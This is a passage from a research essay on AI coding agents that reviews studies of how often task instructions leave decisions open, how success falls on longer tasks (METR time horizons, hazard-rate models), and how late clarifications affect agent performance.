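Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to counting decisions. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. For each session, a classifier did the following:

1. It listed all the meaningful decisions.
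2. It sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run).
3. It attributed each decision to the user or to Claude.

On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. In the charity's donation system, the director would typically decide whether to import lapsed donors' records, and Claude would decide how to store them.

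These figures are shares of decisions, so they don't show whether the number of decisions grows with task length. At the average shares, in a session with ten planning decisions and thirty execution decisions, Claude would make three of the planning decisions and twenty-four of the execution decisions. The shares would be the same in a session with ten times as many decisions of each kind.

The classifier also records who made each decision, but not whether the instructions had already settled it or the user had knowingly left it to Claude. Some of the user's seven planning decisions might have been in the opening instructions, while others might have come up only when Claude asked.

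A typical Claude session has about four turns, and each prompt leads Claude to take about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. This may be because longer stretches of work leave more planning to Claude, or because people who trust Claude with the planning also let it work for longer.

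But some long runs probably happen because the user has specified the work well, which would leave fewer decisions open per action. Anthropic had Claude rate each user's expertise at the task, partly by how precise the user's directions were. A novice's prompt led to about five actions and an expert's to about twelve. The difference was smaller but still present when Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work and similar estimated value.

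Anthropic already has most of what it needs for a better test. Besides the lists of decisions, it has estimates of what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace. Comparing the number of decisions at different estimated prices would show whether bigger jobs contain more decisions, although price is only a rough guide to length and Anthropic warns against reading its estimates literally. To count unanticipated decisions, the classifier would also have to check each decision against what the user had written beforehand.

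### Fewer interventions on harder work

Some of Anthropic's figures seem to contradict the claim that unanticipated decisions increase with task length. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If harder work brings more decisions that need a human, we might expect interventions to rise as people hand over more ambitious tasks.

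However, interventions can fall even as unanticipated decisions increase, if the agent gets better at choosing what the user would have chosen. *SWE-Together* (2026) supports this reading. It turns real coding sessions into tests with a simulated user, and how much the simulated user corrected the agent depended mainly on which agent was doing the work. The fall in interventions from 5.4 to 3.3 is therefore better evidence that agents now make fewer wrong decisions than that they face fewer decisions. This weakens the premise that agents settle some decisions differently from the principal.

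The fall could have other causes. Anthropic says users were giving Claude more autonomy, so some may have been watching less closely. Anthropic's engineers also aren't typical users. In separate research on its own workforce, Anthropic acknowledged that they are in a privileged position, with early access to the newest tools.

Human involvement was also lower on complex tasks when customers used Claude through Anthropic's public API, which lets them build Claude into other software. A human was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

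Lower human involvement in complex tasks doesn't show that those tasks leave fewer questions open. Involvement includes approving actions, and people can easily approve three steps but not three hundred. Anthropic offers this as one explanation, and suggests that complex tasks may also come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to supervise less closely. An agent could ask five important questions during a complex task and still carry out most of its actions with nobody involved. The API data can't show whether this happens, because Anthropic could not link separate calls into sessions.

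Experience also affects how often people interrupt. In Claude Code, new users interrupted in about 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users were about twice as likely to let Claude act without approving each step. People who approve every action can redirect Claude at that point, so they rarely need to interrupt. The interruption rate can therefore nearly double because people supervise differently, even if their tasks leave the same number of decisions open.

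### Logs from outside Anthropic

*SWE-chat*, an independent study by Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), gathered almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. This differs from Anthropic's data, in which Claude asked more often than people interrupted.

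Baumann and colleagues call their figure for questions surprisingly low. They may have counted only questions that Claude asked through a tool that presents the user with options, which is their example of clarification. If so, they missed any questions that Claude typed at the end of an ordinary reply. The samples also differ in their users and dates. The number of questions appears to depend heavily on how researchers count them, so we shouldn't treat it as a count of gaps in instructions.

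Users pushed back far more often than they interrupted. After about 46% of prompts, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. This rate was roughly the same whether the agent wrote all the committed code or only part of it. The reasons for pushback ranged from misunderstood requests to bugs, and Baumann and colleagues did not break the rate down by task length.

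They did find that interruptions cluster at the step that ends planning and starts execution. That step accounts for only 0.1% of the agents' tool calls, but it was the last call before 14.7% of interruptions. Users often redirected the work when they saw the plan, before the agent had changed any code. This resembles the freelance jobs in which clients disclosed most of their added requirements early. But Plan Mode shows users the plan at that point, so the clustering may reflect when people can object rather than when the decisions arise.

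Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, tried to identify the causes of problems that developers complained about. They combined 5,785 sessions from an earlier release of SWE-chat with 14,789 from another source. A language model extracted episodes in which the developer pushed back, and a second pass removed any that the conversation did not support. The model then assigned causes to the remaining 16,118 episodes.

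Underspecified instructions caused 15% of the episodes. In one, a developer asked whether the agent could "paginate" a web page. The agent made the page load more items as the user scrolled, and the developer had to ask how to get to the next page. Even this very short request involved a consequential decision that the developer had not anticipated.

Failures to follow a clear instruction, which are breaches rather than unanticipated decisions, caused 36% of the episodes. The model could not determine the cause of another 27%. These percentages are rough, because Tang and colleagues' two human experts agreed on the cause only 65% of the time, and the model matched their final labels 72% of the time.

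Tang and colleagues also compared agents in code editors with agents that developers run from the command line. Command-line sessions had more user messages (a median of five, versus three) but fewer episodes per message (0.051, versus 0.132). Tang and colleagues link this to other research suggesting that developers use command-line agents for broader delegated tasks. We calculate from their published percentages that there were about 15 episodes of underspecification per 100 editor sessions and about 8 per 100 command-line sessions, so the longer sessions had fewer such episodes in total as well as per message.

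This is the opposite of what the claim about length predicts, but it is weak evidence against the claim. The two groups used different agents for different tasks, and most of the command-line sessions came later, when agents were probably better. A developer who delegates a broad task may also look at less of the result. The data include an episode only if the developer objects in the conversation, which excludes wrong decisions that nobody notices or that the developer fixes by hand without saying so.

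### Tests that researchers could run

The annotations for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified provide data on unclear tasks without the need to wait for someone to object. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that professional developers screened a larger set of issues for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. According to Epoch AI, three people assessed each issue, and the screening removed more than two thirds of the set. OpenAI published the annotations, which also group the issues by how long a fix would take.

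A researcher could use these annotations to check whether people more often judged longer issues to be underspecified. No published analysis seems to have done this. The test would need the annotations for rejected issues as well as the 500 that passed, because the screening was meant to remove vague issues.

A link between length and vagueness could arise simply because people expect a vague issue to take longer to fix. The comparison would also be weak evidence about a forty-hour project, because the issues are small. Of the 500 that passed, 196 would take less than fifteen minutes to fix and only 45 would take more than an hour.

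Tang and colleagues released their labels together with information about every session. A researcher could use these to count episodes of underspecification in short and long real sessions, while keeping the agent and the type of tool the same. The number of messages is a poor measure of task length. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) suggests a better one by estimating from transcripts how long the work would have taken without AI, which is close to the definition of task length used here.

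A much larger sample may also be possible. For a pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic had Claude answer METR's questions about roughly 250,000 Claude Code conversations and published the aggregated answers. The same system can count events and user messages within a conversation. Researchers could therefore use it to count the decisions that the user's instructions didn't settle, and compare short conversations with long ones. They would also need to show some of those decisions to the users, because it's often unclear from a transcript whether a user forgot about a choice or was happy to leave it to Claude.

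## What failure rates on longer tasks show

AI agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer, but this is only indirect evidence that longer tasks contain more unanticipated decisions. Most of the results come from benchmarks with deliberately well-specified tasks. An agent that fails such a task may lack the skill for it or may lose track of its own work, as Anthropic's agents did in early attempts at the Fermat proof.

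*5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, a post that draws on its author's experience at METR, offers these possible explanations:

- Long tasks are less well defined and call for judgement or taste.
- They need specialised know-how.
- They take more steps, and each step brings a small chance of failure.
- They take the agent beyond the lengths of work it met in training, or leave it reading its own earlier mistakes, which may lead it to make more.
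- They require the agent to manage time and computing resources.

Only the lack of definition is closely related to gaps in instructions. According to the post, taste also plays a larger role in METR's longer tasks, even though a program scores them. But an agent that knows what the program will reward and still designs the work badly lacks skill rather than instructions.

### How METR measures the decline

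METR's measurements began with Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They used 170 tasks, ranging from picking the shell script out of four file names (3 seconds) to jobs of many hours, such as making a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster (8 hours). The method has three steps:

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For 21 tasks, researchers had to estimate the time instead.
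2. Each AI agent attempts each task about eight times, and a program scores every attempt. Where a task has a range of scores, a threshold based on human performance separates success from failure.
3. For each agent, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve is *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it should succeed half the time) and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an agent with *h* = 2 hours and β = 0.8, the predicted success rate is 75% on a half-hour task and 36% on a four-hour task. The same agent's 80% horizon is about 21 minutes.

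Because *h* and β determine the whole curve, results at one task length affect the estimates at others. METR acknowledges that an agent's 80% horizon can fall because the agent got better at tasks it seldom completes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The 50% horizon for OpenAI's o3 was about 110 minutes.

Horizons have become harder to measure as agents have improved. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the benchmark contains few very long tasks and that researchers more often have to guess how long people would need for them. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks and new testing software, its estimate for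 GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

METR published a further update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

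These results fit the idea that open-endedness makes tasks harder for agents. They don't show that the agents misunderstood what METR wanted, because an agent can know it should design a useful evaluation and still be bad at designing one.

The trend in horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

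### Success on real work

Records from AI companies cover real work, so they should include more requests that leave out details than tests do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Success varied more by type of work than between these two lengths. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

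In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from such data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about four hours. The OpenAI figure allows for researchers giving agents ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, and for errors in the agents' tools. This makes it more relevant to unanticipated decisions than a benchmark score, but the allowance is for a possible effect and is not a count of ambiguous requests at each task length.

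Part of the difference between benchmarks and real work comes from whose time researchers use to measure a task's length. When METR tested agents on fixes to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would.

A maintainer already knows how the project works and what its owners want, while a contractor has to find out. Some of the contractor's extra hours may therefore go to questions the instructions left open. If so, tasks with more gaps in their instructions would tend to measure as longer in contractors' time, even if they involved no more work.

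### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues came closest to measuring open-endedness when they scored their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, including whether resources are limited, the task is novel, and the environment changes while the agent works. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones, so length alone doesn't account for the failures. Success rates rose about as fast over time on messier tasks as on less messy ones.

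Messiness differs from open-endedness, though. A donation website that other people are editing is a changing environment, even if the director has written down exactly what to build. The instruction "write the summary" leaves a lot unstated without involving scarce resources or a changing environment. The study scored every task automatically, so even the messiest had a settled criterion for success.

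The same researchers read transcripts of 63 failed runs by two older models, GPT-4 and o1. Of o1's 32 failures, they attributed 16 to giving up too early, 7 to faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic, 6 to poor planning or choice of tools, 2 to repeating actions that had already failed, and 1 to something else. They had no category for missing instructions. An agent might give up because it can't tell what the principal wants, but these categories mostly describe lapses in skill or persistence. The researchers also noticed that agents struggled when they had no clear feedback or needed to seek out relevant information. An agent that doesn't look for information will also miss questions it ought to ask.

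### A constant hazard, then a falling one

If a long task is a series of short ones, a simple rule might connect success rates at different lengths. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by the time a human would take. The steady-rate formula for unanticipated decisions has the same form, but Ord's covers failures of every kind.

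Under a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of all two-hour tasks would complete a quarter of four-hour tasks. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32), because three stretches with 80% success each give 0.8³, or 51%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Under the same rule, the 99% horizon would be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

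Ord took the fit as a hint that tasks consist of many subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. A subtask might be choosing between two meanings of "last quarter" or adding up the donations, and the curve would be the same in either case.

Hamilton (2026) tested whether the hazard stays constant, as Ord proposed. He fitted a Weibull curve, exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ), where *s* sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1.

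Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model he tested. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. A worker who completes half of all two-hour tasks would complete 25% of four-hour tasks if κ were 1, 35% if it were 0.6 and 41% if it were 0.37. People would therefore do better than agents on very long tasks, even if both had the same 50% horizon.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate, because κ was significantly below 1 for every model.

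Ord and Hamilton were both cautious about how much the data could settle. Of Hamilton's fourteen models, seven were fitted better by METR's curve and seven by the Weibull curve, yet the curves' predictions differ greatly at very high success rates. Ord notes that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth of METR's. Hamilton also warned that length and difficulty are almost impossible to separate in these data, because tasks that take people longer are usually harder.

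Differences between tasks can make the hazard appear to fall even when no agent becomes safer as it works. If unanticipated decisions cluster at the start, an agent that gets through the first hour should be safer afterwards, which would also make the hazard fall. A falling hazard alone is therefore not enough to connect these failures with the freelance jobs in which clients added most of their requirements early.

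### How a mixture of tasks imitates a falling hazard

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard, and the hazard is constant within each task. The agent has a 90% chance of getting through any hour of an easy task and a 30% chance for a hard one. It succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks, the average of 90% and 30%, and on 45% of two-hour tasks, the average of 81% and 9%. The rates for three and four hours are 38% and 33%.

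From these averages alone, a researcher would calculate that the agent has a 40% chance of failing in the first hour, 25% in the second, 16% in the third and 12% in the fourth. The hazard seems to fall steeply because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early. Easy tasks make up three quarters of the runs that survive the first hour and nine tenths of those that survive the second.

Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao proved a general version in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). If β is at most 1, METR's curve could come entirely from tasks whose hazards are constant but differ from task to task. It could also come from tasks in which the hazard rises. So fitting the curve more precisely with more tasks would not show whether the hazard falls within a task.

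OpenAI's figures cover a mix of real research tasks, including monitoring jobs, which agents usually complete, and coding jobs, which they usually fail. If all the tasks had the same constant hazard, 46% success at two to four hours would imply about 21% at four to eight hours, but OpenAI reports 35%. A falling hazard could explain the difference, but so could the mix of tasks.

### Repeating the same task

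Zhao solves this problem by checking whether an agent that succeeds at a task once succeeds again on a second try. In the mixture of easy and hard tasks, the chance that two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed is 81% for easy tasks and 9% for hard ones, or 45% on average. A single run of a two-hour task has the same average success rate because, with a constant hazard, two separate hours are as risky as two hours in a row.

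Other explanations of the same success curve predict different results for repeated runs:

| How tasks differ | One run of a one-hour task succeeds | Two runs of it both succeed | Length at which one run succeeds as often as both runs did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks of the same length are equally hard, and the hazard falls | 60% | 36% | About 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Half are easy and half are hard, with constant hazards | 60% | 45% | 2 hours |
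| The agent always completes some tasks and never completes the others | 60% | 60% | 1 hour |

If the agent either always or never completes each task, its hazard rises as sharply as possible, because it never fails before a certain point in the task and always fails after it. Under Zhao's assumptions, a matching length of less than twice the original is evidence against a hazard that stays constant or falls on average.

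In METR's data, an agent completes many tasks either every time or never. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 of METR's tasks. Zhao reports from this work that repeated runs all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

Zhao applied the method to both of METR's public releases of individual runs. Runs launched together might fail for a shared reason, such as a faulty server, so Zhao also compared runs from different batches. In the older release, five frontier models had a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes: o4-mini, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For all five, the comparison across batches pointed to a rising hazard. The estimated matching lengths were about 1.2 to 1.35 times the original, and every 95% confidence interval was below the factor of 2 that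 a constant hazard implies.

The newer release gives less consistent results. Only five of its ten frontier models had enough runs in different batches, and three of those five showed signs of a rising hazard. When Zhao used all pairs of runs, nine of the ten did. But when Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had timed people, none of the ten did, nor did any of the six models that Zhao could test on tasks with estimated times. Errors in the human times or a different mix of tasks could be responsible, but Zhao could not determine which.

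No model in either release gave clear evidence of a falling hazard. As Zhao points out, failing to detect a falling hazard doesn't show that there isn't one. The results also depend on several assumptions that METR's data can't verify:

- Once we know how hard a task is, the result of one run gives no information about another.
- The spread of difficulty among tasks is the same at every length.
- METR's type of curve describes the overall success rates correctly.
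- The number of times METR ran a task does not depend on its difficulty in a way that distorts the comparison.
- A two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that goes on for another hour.

The post on failure suggests that longer tasks need more taste or narrower expertise. If so, the equal spread of difficulty is doubtful. The paper is also very new. Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding, although Zhao personally checked the proofs and results.

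Even if the estimates are right, they could be explained in two ways. Errors may compound, so that an agent becomes more likely to fail the longer it works. Or the hazard may stay constant during the work, and difficulty may grow faster than the time people need. Nguyen and Fithian's results make an uneven relation between time and difficulty plausible. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, but that beyond that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Improving the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than improving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

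Unanticipated decisions that interact with each other could also make the hazard rise. But METR tries to write tasks without important gaps, so compounding errors and harder material are more likely explanations for its results.

### Making the same task longer

To separate these explanations, researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths. Zhao suggests running an agent repeatedly on the opening part of a task, then on a longer part that includes it, and so on up to the whole task. Researchers could also insert errors to see whether the agent recovers from them or makes more of its own.

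Zhao mentions experiments by Sinha and colleagues (2026), Serval (2026) and Hou and colleagues (2025) that either lengthen the same task or score each step separately. Keeping the task the same removes the differences in difficulty that make a success curve ambiguous. Cuadron and Gupta similarly scored every request in their coding chains and found that the failure rate did not fall.

For the charity, such an experiment might give an agent the first 100 donor records, then the first 1,000, then all 10,000, in random order and with the same complete rules for merging them. If the agent made more mistakes per hundred records in the longer runs, the length of the run would be a good explanation, because the later records are no harder than the earlier ones. But because the rules would settle every case, the experiment would measure how well the agent keeps following instructions, not how many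 decisions the instructions leave open.

A test of the claim about unanticipated decisions would also have to vary the instructions. Researchers could give agents each task twice, once with complete instructions and once with instructions like those a principal would normally write. They could create the incomplete versions using Pu and colleagues' method of deleting information from office tasks, provided the deletions resembled the gaps that real principals leave.

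Suppose agents with complete instructions succeed at 95% of one-hour tasks and 66% of eight-hour tasks, and agents with ordinary instructions, which leave gaps, succeed at 90% of one-hour tasks. If the gaps do no more damage in longer tasks, agents with ordinary instructions should succeed at about 63% of eight-hour tasks. If the gaps cause wrong decisions at the same rate every hour, those agents should succeed at about 43%. Success falls a long way in both cases, so we can learn little about the gaps from the fall alone. We have to compare it with the fall under complete instructions.

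## What a missed decision costs and whether agents notice it

Pu and colleagues gave AI agents the same tasks with complete instructions and with details missing, but did not compare short tasks with long ones. Their experiment and two later ones test whether agents make the wrong choice when a decision is left open, and whether the damage grows until someone notices.

### Removing details from instructions

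Pu and colleagues work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models. Their method, LHAW, makes incomplete versions of well-specified tasks in four steps:

1. A language model picks out details that someone could remove from the instructions, and labels each with one of the four dimensions introduced earlier: goal, constraint, input or context.
2. The model scores each detail from 0 to 1 on how badly a wrong value would damage the result, and on how easily an agent could work out the right value. The priority of a detail is the first score multiplied by one minus the second. An output file name that only the principal knows gets 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. An input file that the agent could find by listing a folder gets 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.
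3. The model rewrites the instructions without one or two of these details, favouring those with high priority.
4. Agents attempt the shortened task several times, and Pu and colleagues classify it by what happens.

They discard shortened tasks that have turned into different but complete tasks. The rest fall into three classes:

| Class | Result of repeated attempts | Example from the charity |
|---|---|---|
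| Outcome-critical | The agent always fails | The director leaves out the file name that the accountant's software expects |
| Divergent | The agent sometimes succeeds, and its attempts end differently | The director writes "last quarter", and some attempts chart June to August while others chart July to September |
| Benign | The agent always succeeds | The director doesn't name the donor file, but the folder contains only one |

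One test used MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which agents have to choose and use software tools. A task counted as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at 100% of the original tasks, 60.5% with one detail removed and 38.7% with two removed. When it could ask a simulated user questions, the last two rates rose to 73.7% and 80.6%.

Opus 4.5 scored 100% because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that it and two other models had already solved. Some of the fall may therefore be due to chance. Even on the benign tasks, where the missing detail should make no difference, Opus 4.5 scored 90%.

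The size of the fall also depends on the mix of tasks. Pu and colleagues chose 50 outcome-critical, 30 divergent and 20 benign tasks. Opus 4.5 succeeded at 14% of the outcome-critical tasks, 73% of the divergent ones and 90% of the benign ones, and 43 of its 53 failures were on outcome-critical tasks. With a different mix, the same agent's success rate could have fallen far more or far less, so the averages don't show how much damage a typical forgotten detail does.

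The damage also did not rise steadily with the number of missing details. Opus 4.5 succeeded 60.5% of the time with one detail missing. If a second missing detail reduced success by the same proportion as the first, its rate would have fallen to about 37% (0.605²), close to the 38.7% it achieved. The same calculation predicts a fall from 44.7% to 20% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but its rate fell only to 40.3%. The tasks with one detail removed differed from those with two removed, which may explain some of this.

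Vague details did more harm than missing ones in a test of Google's Gemini 3 Flash on office tasks. The agent succeeded at 29.6% of tasks when Pu and colleagues deleted details from the instructions, and at 19.2% when they replaced those details with vague phrases such as "the file". They suggest that a vague phrase often leads an agent to make a confident wrong assumption, while a deleted detail may leave a gap that the agent can notice.

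On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs to real software, missing details did less harm. Average success across the models was 91% on the original tasks, 73% on the shortened ones and 79% on the shortened ones when agents could ask questions. The existing code probably supplied some of the missing details. Results from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm where agents do office work, are harder to interpret. Opus 4.5 solved only 54% of the outcome-critical tasks there even with complete instructions, so some of them may have been labeled outcome-critical because they were hard.

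These results support the premise that agents settle some decisions differently than the principal would. Most models did better when they could ask questions, but they usually did not regain their original success rates. In a summary of the work, Pu and colleagues suggest that missing information can cause further failures once work has begun. If so, the timing of the answer should matter.

### When the answer arrives late

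Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* by supplying missing details at chosen moments. They ran agents more than 6,000 times on 84 of the shortened LHAW tasks. In some runs the agent had complete instructions, and in others it never got the missing detail. In the rest, it received a message with the detail 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through.

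The researchers timed each message by the number of actions the same agent had needed with complete instructions. If it had needed 20, the message arrived around action 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18. The message might casually mention that the user wanted the result as a CSV file, a simple format for tables. The agents could not ask questions, so the results show the value of an answer regardless of whether the agent would have thought to ask.

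The table gives success rates for the types of detail with the most informative results. As in LHAW, an agent had three attempts at each task.

| Missing detail and benchmark | Complete instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
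| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

On MCP-Atlas, information about the goal helped a lot at 10% of the run and hardly at all by 70%. One task asked for data in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis. Without further information, the agents produced JSON, which spreadsheet users usually don't want. An agent that learned early that the user wanted CSV used it from the start. When the agents learned this at the halfway point, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. By 90%, all three had already finished the job in the wrong format.

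Missing inputs did less harm at first, because an agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can search the database and may find it. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs stays somewhat useful until about halfway. The evidence is thin, since the difference between 0.36 and 0.33 is about one success among 28 combinations of task and model.

The paper's own figures contradict the stronger claim in its abstract that supplying any type of missing information after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never supplying it. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned a constraint 90% of the way through the run had a success rate of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for agents that never learned it. Late information about the goal helped even more there, raising the rate from 0.46 to 0.71. The best example of late information doing harm is on MCP-Atlas, where agents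 that learned an input detail at the 90% point had a success rate of 0.25, compared with 0.33 for agents that never learned it.

The SWE-Bench Pro figures probably make late answers look somewhat better than they are. An agent could finish some of the tasks in a single action, so all five messages arrived at the same moment. Gulati and colleagues kept these tasks in the averages. The samples are also small. Agents that learned an input detail at 10% of the run did better than agents with complete instructions, perhaps by chance or perhaps because a separate message is easier to notice than a line in a long prompt.

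The benchmarks also involve different kinds of work. MCP-Atlas tasks take 6 to 20 actions and typically have one correct approach, so a few wrong steps use up much of the run. On TheAgentCompany, agents with complete information about the goal succeeded only 20% of the time, so timing could make little difference.

Agents wasted more work on all three benchmarks when the message with the missing information came later. Gulati and colleagues counted the actions that an agent took before this message but did not take in its run with complete instructions. Moving the message from 10% to 90% of the way through the run raised the share of such actions from 0% to 22% on TheAgentCompany and from 38% to 53% on MCP-Atlas. These are upper limits on the waste, because an agent may learn something useful from an action such as searching a database for the right table.

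This is fairly good evidence that a wrong decision takes more work to correct the longer it stands. Whether the delay also makes the final result worse depends on the task and on whether the agent still has time to redo the work. None of these runs measures damage that begins after delivery, such as trustees acting on a wrong chart.

### What a late answer can recover

Gulati and colleagues explain the effect of timing with a simple formula, *V*(*t*) ≤ *V*(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*)). *V*(*t*) is the gain in success from supplying the missing detail at time *t*, and *V*(0) is the gain from supplying it at the start. *C*(*t*) is the agent's *commitment*, the share of its actions up to time *t* that depended on the detail. They assume that the agent can't undo those actions.

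Suppose the director asks an agent to export the donor list but forgets to say that it should be a CSV file. The agent's chance of success is 80% if it knows the format from the start and 40% if it never finds out, so *V*(0) is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. When the director mentions the format, the agent has already taken ten actions, six of them to build a JSON file. Its commitment is therefore 0.6, so the late message can add at most 0.40 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.16, and the chance of success is at most 56%.

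Gulati and colleagues expected commitment to rise fastest for goals and context, because these affect almost everything the agent does. They expected it to rise more evenly for inputs, and they expected late constraints to be disruptive. In one example, agents learned halfway through a budget report that all figures should be in thousands. Some then introduced rounding errors while converting figures they had already written.

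The formula undervalues an answer in short runs. If an agent has taken only one action, and that action depended on the missing detail, its commitment is 1 and the formula implies that the answer is worthless. But the agent could redo that action and carry on. Dividing by the number of actions in the whole job would avoid this.

The assumption that agents can't undo their actions also fits some decisions much better than others. An agent can convert a JSON file to CSV in seconds, even forty actions later, but it can't recall an email sent to four thousand lapsed donors. The harm from a wrong decision therefore depends on which actions the agent takes before anyone notices, as well as on how long it works. *AM-Bench* (2026), a study of agents with underspecified tasks, recommends that the software around a model support clarification before actions that depend on unresolved requirements.

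### How often agents ask

In a second study, Gulati and colleagues gave three models incomplete office tasks and a tool for asking the user questions. Each model had 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the models asked, the first question came on average 43% of the way through the session for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5.

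The agents' prompt included a warning that critical information might be missing and an instruction to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked more questions than Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded in only 3% of sessions, compared with 11% for Sonnet 4.5. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't show that the extra questions did any harm.

How often a model asks for clarification also varies greatly between experiments. On tasks from the same simulated company, Pu and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% of attempts, GPT-5.2 in 87% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11%. Clarification rates vary in everyday use too.

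A single sentence in the instructions can change how often an agent asks questions. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer questions and it should not guess, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Over 300 attempts, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the executive 124. The questions raised its average score for partial progress by 25.6 points with the waiting user and by 16.7 with the executive. A charity director who tells an agent "don't bother me with details" may therefore get a worse database.

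An agent that doesn't ask may still say what it chose. *AgentHabit* (2026), a study of how agents behave on everyday tasks, distinguishes agents that proceed on a stated assumption from those that treat the assumption as fact. If an agent writes "I have taken last quarter to mean July to September" above the chart, the director can correct it in a minute. A researcher who counts only questions would miss the difference between this agent and one that doesn't mention its assumption.

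### Gaps that appear during the work

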